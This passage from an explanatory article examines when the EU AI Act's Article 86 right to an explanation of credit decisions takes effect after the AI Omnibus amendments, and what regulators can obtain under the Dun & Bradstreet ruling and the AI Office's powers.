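This right, set out in Article 86 of the AI Act, appears to be in force already but to have little practical effect until 2 December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus, whose text the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted in June, neither changed nor postponed Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments delayed the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendments do not directly address how this delay affects Article 86, so the conclusion is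 an inference from how the provisions fit together.

The Act will generally apply to high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a person refuses an application in 2028 based on the output of a program unchanged since 2026, the applicant might therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR's right already applies to fully automated refusals, however.

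### What inspectors can obtain

A regulator often needs more information than the applicant because it has to check whether the lender's explanation is true. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court held that a company cannot refuse to explain a decision just because the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied people access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

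This lets different people receive different explanations. The applicant could get a few sentences about the debt limit, while the authority could examine the formula and other applicants' scores, much as the Austrian court's expert had wanted CK to do herself.

The AI Omnibus gives similar powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The office can order the companies it supervises to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. Its inspectors can copy records and question staff, and it can fine companies that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It supervises, among others, systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, but generally not the high-risk systems of banks, which have their own regulators.

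Access to the system matters because a written explanation from the company could be plausible without being faithful. With access to the lender's program, an inspector could enter a debt of €4,000 and see whether the program approved the loan, then read the code to confirm that it set two limits. If the lender used a neural network, the inspector could still test it with the same debt, but reading the code would not reveal how the network used the postcode.
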